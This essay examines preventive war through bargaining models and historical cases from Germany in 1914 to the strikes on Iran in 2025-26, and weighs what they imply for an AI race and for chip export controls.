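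The same example shows why sabotage could be attractive in an AI race. War lowers the declining state's payoff by 10, the extra loss is 20, and the state thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of that loss. Its payoff is then −1.25 from waiting and −4 from war. If sabotage lowers the payoff by 0.5 but is certain to prevent the extra loss, the state ends up with 0.5, which is better than either. It would still prefer sabotage to waiting if it thought the chance of sabotage starting the war was as high as 35%. If sabotage only halved the chance of the extra loss, that limit would fall to about 16%. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter a deliberate war without deterring acts that could lead to one.

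*Hassling as Money Burning* argues that low-level conflict can also discourage war by making victory less valuable. If minor fighting is likely to continue even after a war, the declining state has less reason to start one. On this view, some costly and inconclusive operations are worth tolerating because they prevent war.

But a better ability to sabotage is not always an advantage. Schram's later model in *When Deterrence Fails* assumes that the rising state does not know how good its rival is at sabotage, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking sabotage. He finds that improving the rival's ability can change the rising state's behavior in ways that produce worse outcomes. In an AI race, a government that expected sabotage might hide its training runs or spread them over more sites. Its rival would then know less about the shift in power, and Debs and Monteiro identify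 such uncertainty as a cause of preventive war.

### Whether leaders reason this way

Leaders cannot make this calculation precisely, because nobody knows the chance of winning a war over AI to the nearest ten percentage points, or how to compare the harm of a nuclear exchange with the value of a market. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. He expects this error to be most common when the officials in charge of diplomacy have no part in the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience. Misplaced certainty can make war more likely. In the example, a government whose evidence supported a one-in-eight chance of disaster might treat the disaster as certain and attack.

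The model also treats each country as a single actor. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole if winning would help the faction stay in power. He also questions the assumption that peace is free. A state that can deter its rival every year may still prefer to fight because deterrence costs so much. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war. An AI race could create similar pressure, because each side has to keep buying new chips to hold its position.

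Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics are important causes of war, but he argues that one cannot tell how much they matter without first knowing what rational states would do. He gives an example that suggests leaders are not fully rational. If a rival refuses to back down in a crisis, a rational leader should consider that the rival may be stronger than he had thought, but Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which a leader reasoned this way.

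The model is therefore more useful for identifying what pushes a state toward attack than for predicting whether it will attack. It implies that the pressure grows when power shifts faster, when the declining state expects a worse peace, or when it expects war to do it less harm. A leader can feel this pressure without quantifying it. Researchers still use this approach to study AI. Fearon wrote about AI and nuclear weapons in a 2025 essay, and the think tank RAND has built game models of the AI race.

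Like Levy, Fearon doubts that the preventive motive causes wars by itself. He thinks fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders in 1914 much more willing to risk war. But at the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

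## Leaders who attacked because they thought time was against them

Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941, Israel in 1981, and Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026 all attacked partly because their leaders expected to be worse off later. Germany and Japan began wars against great powers and lost them. Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites of much weaker countries, and experts still disagree about how long the strikes delayed those countries' nuclear programs. Because all of these leaders attacked, the cases cannot show how often fear of decline leads to war.

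### Germany in 1914

By 1914, German generals thought Russia would soon be too strong for them to fight. Russia had adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the Great Program, which the generals expected it to finish by about 1917. New railways would also let Russia mobilize faster, and Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before the Russian army was ready. According to Roads to the Great War (2021), a history blog, most German officials still thought little of the Russian army as it was, but worried that it was getting stronger.

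In May 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances, because Germany could not match Russia's numbers. According to Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, Moltke also told him that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war.

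Jagow shared the fear but was less eager to act on it. On July 18, he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

The most disputed piece of evidence is a meeting on December 8, 1912, later known as the war council. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just learned that Britain would probably side with France in a European war, and he summoned his top generals and admirals. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), they decided to put off any general war until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest battleships, which would take until the summer of 1914. War did break out that summer. But Admiral Müller, who attended the meeting, wrote in his diary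 that it had almost no results (*The “War Council”*, 1912). He complained that Moltke, Germany's top general, wanted war as soon as possible but did not propose an ultimatum that would start one. The diary is good evidence that Moltke already wanted war in 1912, but much weaker evidence that anyone had set a date.

The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War. In his view, unrest at home and the belief that time was against Germany strongly drove its leaders to fight before 1917. Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay reviewed by H-Diplo/ISSF, thinks Fischer read too much into many of his documents and doubts that unrest at home pushed Germany to expand. Yet he accepts the usual view that the war was preventive. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine disputes the arms race's role in causing the war and attributes the race to the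 great powers' habit of using armed threats to intimidate one another.

Fear of Russia alone also does not explain the timing, because German generals had proposed a first strike before and been turned down. Ferguson writes in *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* that Moltke won over the Kaiser and the civilian leaders only in the summer of 1914. By then they had other reasons to take risks. A Serbian nationalist had killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria was Germany's only dependable ally, and many in Berlin hoped that Russia would back down. When Russia did not, Germany had a preemptive motive as well as a preventive one. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum of July 29, Moltke (1914) treated a war with both Russia and France as inevitable and pressed the chancellor to mobilize early.

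The generals were right that Russia was growing stronger, but they also expected it to attack Germany once it had finished arming, and there is little evidence that it planned to. The war killed about two million German soldiers and ended Germany's monarchy. The generals had expected Russia to be too strong to fight by 1917. It collapsed in revolution that year, though the war did much to cause this.

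### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China for four years by the summer of 1941, and it bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In late July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands did the same, and by August Japan could buy almost no oil abroad.

Japanese leaders now had two reasons to think time was against them. One was a shortage of oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor at the end of July that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or for eighteen months if it went to war. In October he told other leaders that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour. The other was American shipbuilding. In 1940, Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as America's in late 1941, and Japanese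 planners expected this to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, Nagano (1941) told an imperial conference on September 6 (a formal meeting of Japan's leaders before the emperor) that oil and other war materials were running down day by day. By the second half of 1942, he said, American preparations would be so far along that Japan would find it hard to resist. He expected that Japan would probably win a decisive naval battle, but that the United States would then fight on with its greater industry and resources, and Japan had no means of invading it or breaking its will. He proposed to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia quickly and then hold out. After that, he thought, the outcome would depend on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

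According to the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, the conference agreed that Japan would decide on war at once if, by early October, diplomacy offered no prospect of meeting its demands. The decision's opening passage, in *Lines of Action in the Execution of Japan's National Policy*, presents this as a matter of "self-preservation and self-defense".

When the deadline came, the leaders disagreed about whether to keep talking. According to a record published by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, the foreign minister told four colleagues on October 12 that an agreement with the United States was still possible. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw troops from China. Prime Minister Konoe resigned four days later, and Tojo replaced him.

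An imperial conference on November 5 set the end of the month as the new deadline for diplomacy. Officials there estimated that even if Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, its oil reserves would fall from 8.4 million kiloliters to 2.55 million after one year of war and 150,000 after two. They expected oil from the captured fields to raise the reserves to only 700,000 after three. On November 27, Tokyo received an American note calling for withdrawal from China and Indochina. According to JACAR's *Data commentary*, the government then saw no chance of a breakthrough, and another imperial conference decided on war on December 1. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, Hawaiian time.

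Japan's leaders were right about both oil and ships. But war made the oil shortage worse, because American submarines sank the tankers carrying oil from the captured fields, and by 1945 much of the fleet could not leave port. Japan could have kept its independence without a war by giving up China, but the army refused. Many of Japan's leaders also expected Germany to win in Europe, which would have left the United States and Britain weaker against Japan.

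Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all of Japan's oil. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that he did not. The freeze allowed Japan to apply for licenses to buy limited amounts of lower-grade fuel, and Roosevelt seems to have planned to tighten or loosen sales as he saw fit. But Japan also needed officials to release the money to pay for the fuel, and a committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, never did. Roosevelt was away in August meeting Churchill. When he learned in September that no oil was moving, he let the policy stand.

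Waldo Heinrichs argued in *Threshold of War* (1988) that Roosevelt wanted the pressure on Japan, partly to keep it from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was invading. Anderson's account better explains why the licenses existed at all, while Heinrichs's better explains why Roosevelt did nothing when he learned they were useless. Japan's leaders saw only that the oil had stopped, whether or not Roosevelt had intended it.

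### How far the oil cutoff resembles chip controls

The oil cutoff is a precedent for American controls on selling AI chips to China, because in both cases the United States used its hold over a vital import to limit a rival in Asia. The comparison is weaker on most of the points that made the cutoff dangerous.

The clearest difference is that oil is used up when it is burned, while a chip can run for years. Japan grew weaker every day as its navy burned oil, even if nobody else grew stronger. If China got no more chips and the rest of the world doubled its stock in a year, China would have nearly as much computing power as before but only about half its former share of the total. Chip controls therefore resemble American shipbuilding more than the loss of oil, because they make China fall behind without disabling the chips it already has.

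American shipbuilding alone had not pushed Japan into war. Congress voted for the larger fleet in July 1940. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a Japanese history of the period, the Japanese navy staff had only a very rough study of a war against the United States and Britain by March 1941, and Japan had long hoped to get oil from the Dutch East Indies peacefully. Japan's leaders already had a general fear of decline, and the fuel shortage gave them a deadline months away.

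China also has better substitutes than Japan did. Japan tried to make synthetic oil from coal but produced far too little, and it could get the nearest alternative supply only by conquest. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, copy the outputs of American models, and write more efficient software. Washington is trying to close some of these routes, but closing all of them at once would be hard. China could not solve its problem by conquest as easily as Japan hoped to. An oil field can produce again after repairs, but Taiwan's chip factories depend on a steady supply of foreign machines, parts and expertise.

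It is harder to judge how closely China resembles Japan in domestic production. Japan produced only about 7% of the oil it used and could not add to the oil under its soil, whereas China can build more chip factories. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about a fifth of the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the compute available to China that year. But Huawei still depends partly on foreign memory, and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. If Chinese leaders came to think that their factories could never catch up, their position would look more like Japan's.

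The cases differ most today in how much each military depends on the restricted supply. Japan's ships and aircraft could not move without oil. China's missiles, ships and aircraft do not need the newest AI chips, so China could still defend itself if it lost access to them. But if AI became decisive in war, or Chinese leaders believed it soon would, losing access would make them fear for the country's safety as Japan's leaders did, even if China's existing weapons still worked.

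The diplomatic way out is the one point on which China may be worse off than Japan was. Japan could probably have had its oil back by leaving China and Indochina, though its leaders were unwilling to do so. The main purpose of the chip controls is to limit what China can do with advanced AI, so it is not clear what Beijing could offer to have them lifted. However, the controls come with no deadline and no demand for a humiliating retreat, and Washington has already tightened and loosened them.

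Today's chip controls are thus less likely than the 1941 oil cutoff to make war look urgent. The most dangerous control would be a sudden and nearly complete cutoff when Beijing believed that its survival depended on compute. The 1941 case also suggests that officials can cause such a cutoff by the way they enforce a rule, perhaps without their president having planned it.

### Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981

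On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in a raid that took less than two minutes and in which no Israelis died. The raid is usually cited as an example of a successful preventive strike. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter traces the belief that it kept nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands and argues that this belief is wrong.

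Israel's government thought it had only months to bomb the French-built reactor, because it expected the reactor to start up that summer, and bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli agents had already tried sabotage, damaging the reactor's cores at a French factory in April 1979, and they may have killed three engineers who worked for the program. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election three weeks after the raid and did not trust his opponents to act if they won.

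The urgency of the danger depended on how much plutonium the reactor could make. Reiter collected several estimates. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and less advanced designs need more, so the times in the last column are the shortest possible.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
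| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was most likely, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Evading them would have been difficult. Reiter notes that French technicians were always at the site, and that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving heavy, highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

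After the raid, Saddam freed his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Meanwhile, it hid its new sites with advice from the KGB.

The best argument for the raid is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved slow and difficult. Jeremy Tamsett, whose work Reiter discusses, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had one even without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved the problems of weapon design. By 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand. One former inspector estimated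 that Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and accepts part of both arguments. The raid pushed Iraq onto a harder technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter disagrees about the starting point, reporting that in 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons.

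The evidence therefore favors the view that the raid destroyed a reactor of limited military use and made Saddam want a bomb more, but it is not conclusive, because nobody knows what he would have done with Osirak intact. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies the work of the political scientist Scott Silverstone to the raid. Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The outcome also depended on luck. Iraq's program ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

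### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Braut-Hegghammer suggested in a 2011 brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country at an early stage may give up because rebuilding costs too much. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner and has more reason to want a deterrent. She named Iran as a country that might build a bomb sooner if attacked.

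Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters explainer published in The Straits Times in October 2026, gives evidence for and against that claim. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It was much less clear that Iran had decided to build any, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no credible sign of an organized weapons program.

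The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and began a much longer war. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although most experts thought it was years away from one, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons. He said Israel was about to strike and Iran would have retaliated against Americans, which is closer to a preemptive argument. He also said Iran was building up missiles and drones to shield its nuclear program, so a later attack would have been harder.

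The war has continued rather than ending with a single successful raid. In June 2026, after talks stalled, the United States launched new airstrikes and Iran fired on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). On August 2, Trump announced a halt to the strikes, according to La Nación's *Trump anunció que Estados Unidos cesará los ataques contra Irán* (2026). He said the understanding behind the halt would fully reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but it did not hold. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, from early December, describes a continuing American blockade, attacks on tankers in the strait, and oil prices more than 30% above their prewar level. Trump said then that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The fighting has also reached commercial data centers in the Gulf, which a later section covers.

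Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long the strikes have delayed its program. Ephraim Asculai, a former Israeli nuclear official, says in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay it by no more than another two or three years. Iran still has the trained people, the knowledge and most of the equipment. But there is no public sign that it is rushing to rebuild. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no repairs at any of the damaged sites since June 2025, and even Israel does not claim that Iran is now enriching uranium.

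Inspectors now know far less than they did before the attacks. They had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Grossi believes that a little more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, but Iran has not let his inspectors check. As long as much of that stock survives, Iran could in principle enrich it to weapons grade with relatively few centrifuges. Another suspected site, at Pickaxe Mountain, prompted new alarm in September, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), and Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it.

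So far, the strikes have clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and there is no visible sign of the faster pursuit of a bomb that Braut-Hegghammer feared. But outsiders took years to learn what Iraq did after Osirak, and Iran has similar reasons to hide its work. The attackers have also had to keep asking whether they need to strike again. An attack on an AI project could leave the same uncertainty, because the people who know how to train the model would probably survive, and copies of their work might too.

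### Loss aversion and overconfidence

Japan's leaders chose a war that their own naval chief did not know how to win. One proposed explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people also tend to take risks when they face losses. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% took the certain sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although its average loss was larger.

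Like the people choosing between losses, a leader who expects decline sees peace as a certain loss and war as offering some chance of avoiding it. Whether he sees peace this way depends largely on what he already counts as his. Japan's army counted its conquests in China as Japan's own, so giving them up felt like a loss rather than the end of a costly venture.

Loss aversion is hard to prove from documents, because a leader who expected his country to lose its independence could choose a desperate war without any bias, as in the bargaining model with an extra loss. Japan fits the psychological account fairly well, because its leaders had a way to avoid the war and chose a gamble they described as poor. Israel in 1981 fits it less well, because its leaders expected to destroy the reactor with little loss and did so.

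Loss aversion explains why pessimistic leaders take risks, but leaders on the eve of war are often optimistic. RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023) cites Russia, which feared for its security yet expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) suggests that people think differently once they have made a decision. Beforehand, they compare their options with a fairly open mind. Afterward, they focus on carrying out the decision, pay less attention to unwelcome information, and overestimate their control over events. Leaders who come to see war as unavoidable make the same mental shift, even if the other side could still be persuaded to settle. They then consider fewer compromises and approve more ambitious plans.

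The evidence from 1914 and 1941 is mixed. In his memorandum of July 29, 1914, Moltke treated war as inevitable, but he sounded fatalistic rather than confident. Nagano sounded both fatalistic and confident in his speech of September 1941. He said that his views rested entirely on the assumption that war could not be avoided, and he predicted victory in a decisive battle and then an "invincible position", but he admitted that Japan could not force the United States to give up. If the theory is right, Nagano should have grown more confident as war approached, but a single speech cannot show whether he did.

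The two explanations can also work in sequence. Fear of loss can make leaders accept a risky war, and deciding to fight can then make the war seem less risky to them. Deadlines may speed this up. The September conference gave Japan's diplomats about a month to negotiate while the armed forces prepared to fight, so many officials were carrying out a war plan before their government had made a final decision for war. The Belfer Center's *Crossing the Rubicon* warns that these biases are unconscious and hard to correct. It advises leaders to plan for them in advance, so the best time to question an attack is before anyone has set a date for it.

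## Leaders who feared a rising rival and did not attack

American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large atomic arsenal, and later planned strikes on China's nuclear plants before China had a bomb. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if the Soviet Union struck those plants. No attack followed, so these cases do not appear on lists of wars, but officials left a good record of why the government held back in two of the three.

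### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. The historian Gentile found that the idea of striking an enemy that seemed to be preparing an air attack became widespread in American planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because most Americans disliked the thought of striking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote more bluntly in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons.

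The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. This gave the United States a clear window of opportunity to attack, and a few officials said so in public. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A week later, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

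The government had already considered the idea in secret. From February to April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that drafted *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy for the National Security Council. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous fall. His team expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. A passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine defines the critical date as the day the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs. The planners assumed about half would hit their targets, and that 100 hits would seriously damage the United States.

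Nitze's team nevertheless rejected preventive war. Their military reason was that it would probably not work. The United States could attack only with atomic bombs, and they did not expect bombing alone to make Moscow surrender. The Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the allies America was trying to protect. (A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.)

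The other reasons were moral and political. The team thought responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that even more people in Western Europe would doubt the war was just. After a victory, the United States would then be trying to build a peaceful order among nations that distrusted it. The team still supported preemption, in which American forces would strike once a Soviet attack was on its way but before it landed.

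They could also outbuild the Soviet Union instead of attacking it. The United States was devoting about 22% of its national product to the military, foreign aid and investment, and they thought it could devote more than 50% in an emergency. The Soviet Union was already devoting about 40% of a much smaller economy. The United States could therefore reverse its decline by spending more. Nitze's team wrote the paper to win support for that spending, which gave them some reason to make the other options look bad, but the military objection to attacking did not depend on that motive.

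The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that the question stayed open well after 1950. The asset was the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He found that much of the government feared this loss, and that the fear affected how boldly the government acted. Officials avoided a showdown in late 1950, when they felt weak, and accepted more risk once the American military buildup had taken effect.

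President Eisenhower had doubts both about attacking the Soviet Union and about holding back. In a letter to his secretary of state in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear device, he worried about the cost of deterrence. If it became unbearable, he suggested, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. In 1954, a study group under the Joint Chiefs raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious menace. Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's principles.

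Eisenhower decided against preventive war. That June, he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. In August, he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war, and at the end of the year his administration wrote the rejection into its basic security policy. His private letter shows that he had at least considered preventive war, although he rejected it in public.

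### The United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963 to 1964

President Kennedy regarded China's leaders as more reckless than the Soviet Union's. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) gives the fullest account of his response, based on newly declassified documents. In January 1963, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

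In April, the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a naval blockade, air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called the overt use of force unrealistic because China might retaliate and, even if it signed, there was no guarantee it would keep its word. He thought a strike had much better prospects if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

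So in July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Premier Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that those without the bomb shouted the loudest, and that getting it would make China more restrained.

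The planning continued without him. In September, Taiwan's security chief proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether China wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. In December, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional bombing campaign. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites.

### Robert Johnson's studies and the September 1964 decision

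Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first civilian official to analyze in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve. In an October 1963 study, he argued that China wanted the bomb to deter attacks on its territory and would remain cautious after getting it. American weapons could reach China, but China could not yet reach the United States. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), Johnson thought that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this imbalance. He expected China to keep probing borders and supporting revolutionaries, much as before.

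His second study, finished in April 1964, compared four kinds of attack: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. He thought a successful attack would give India, and perhaps Japan, less reason to build a bomb. But it would gain only four or five years, perhaps, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and foreign opinion would turn against the United States. Johnson also warned that Washington might not know where all the targets were.

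He had more reason for that warning than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and had identified a site at Baotou as the reactor that would make it. China was in fact using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson's study described as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. By January 1964, that plant had made its first usable material. Even a perfect raid on Baotou alone would have risked a war without stopping the bomb.

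As signs of a coming Chinese nuclear test grew, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers met on September 15, 1964, and recommended letting the test happen rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to approach Moscow again. Johnson approved the same day. Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on October 16, earlier than American intelligence had expected. In late August it had predicted that the test would not come until after the end of the year.

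It is hard to say which reason counted most. Burr and Richelson point to the president's wish to avoid any war with China, the Soviet refusal, and the November election, in which he ran as the peace candidate. Robert Johnson's work probably helped, because a summary reached the president's desk, but nobody has shown that he read it. Kennedy never saw either study, and nobody knows what he would have done.

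George Rathjens, an arms control official, disputed the studies' reasoning in December 1964. He argued that losing two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than China, so even a small Chinese arsenal mattered. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done more harm than good. That is too certain a claim about an attack that never happened, but China did behave as cautiously as the State Department had predicted. Instead of attacking, Washington used trade controls to try to keep advanced products out of the Chinese program.

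### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years after Dobrynin's reply, the Soviet government was more worried about Chinese nuclear weapons than Washington was. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on an island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty men. A larger battle followed there two weeks later, and in August the two sides clashed again on the border with Xinjiang, the region with China's nuclear test site.

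On August 18, Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials asked communist governments in Europe similar questions, and the director of the CIA told reporters about this.

Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet sounding was a real inquiry, a threat meant to push China to negotiate, or both. If it was a threat, it seems to have worked. Premier Alexei Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport on September 11, and border talks began in October.

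Historians know less about why the Soviets held back than about why the Americans did, because they have seen far fewer of the Soviet documents. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to remove the Chinese threat once and for all. By his account, Nikolai Ogarkov of the general staff answered that one or two bombs would not destroy a country of China's size, while a bigger attack would start an endless war. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had some nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all.

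The American response was also discouraging. In mid-August, President Nixon told his advisers that it would be against American interests for China to be smashed, and in September the State Department said publicly that it could not ignore a major escalation. The journalist Patrick Tyler, however, has argued that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike. In both 1963 and 1969, the government considering an attack wanted the other superpower's consent and did not get it.

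### What separated restraint from attack

The table compares these three cases with Germany, Japan, Iraq and Iran. Its entries are rough judgments of how each situation looked to the leaders who had to decide.

| Case | Expected retaliation | Chance that attack works | Certainty about the threat | Expected shift in power | Allies and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1950–54 | Loss of Western Europe, later atomic attack | Poor | High | Very large | Mostly against |
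| US and China, 1963–64 | Attack on Taiwan or US bases | Fair, for four or five years | Disputed | Disputed | Moscow against, Taiwan for |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Long land war, perhaps a few nuclear weapons | Doubtful | High | Large | US against |
| Germany, 1914 | War with several great powers | Fair, but falling | High about Russian arms, low about intent | Large | Austria for |
| Japan, 1941 | War with a stronger power | Poor | High | Large | Army for |
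| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Limited | Good | Low | Large | Condemnation likely, opposition less willing |
| Israel, US and Iran, 2025 | Missiles, threat to oil shipping | Good for known sites | Disputed | Large | Two allies together |

The size of the expected shift in power does not distinguish leaders who attacked from those who did not. In 1950, American officials expected the Soviet Union to become able to devastate the United States, a shift at least as large as any that German generals feared from Russia's railways. Certainty about the threat did not make attack more likely either. American officials did not attack even though they knew the Soviet Union had the bomb, while Israel bombed a reactor whose military value is still disputed.

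The expected retaliation and the chance of success explain these decisions better. In all three cases of restraint, officials expected either a much wider war or a result that would not last. In 1981, Israel expected to destroy the reactor without much difficulty and without starting a major war. Germany and Japan do not fit this pattern, since both attacked strong enemies. Unlike Truman, their leaders thought they had no acceptable alternative. The United States could outspend the Soviet Union and could deter China with a far larger arsenal. Japan's only alternative was to leave China, which its army refused to do.

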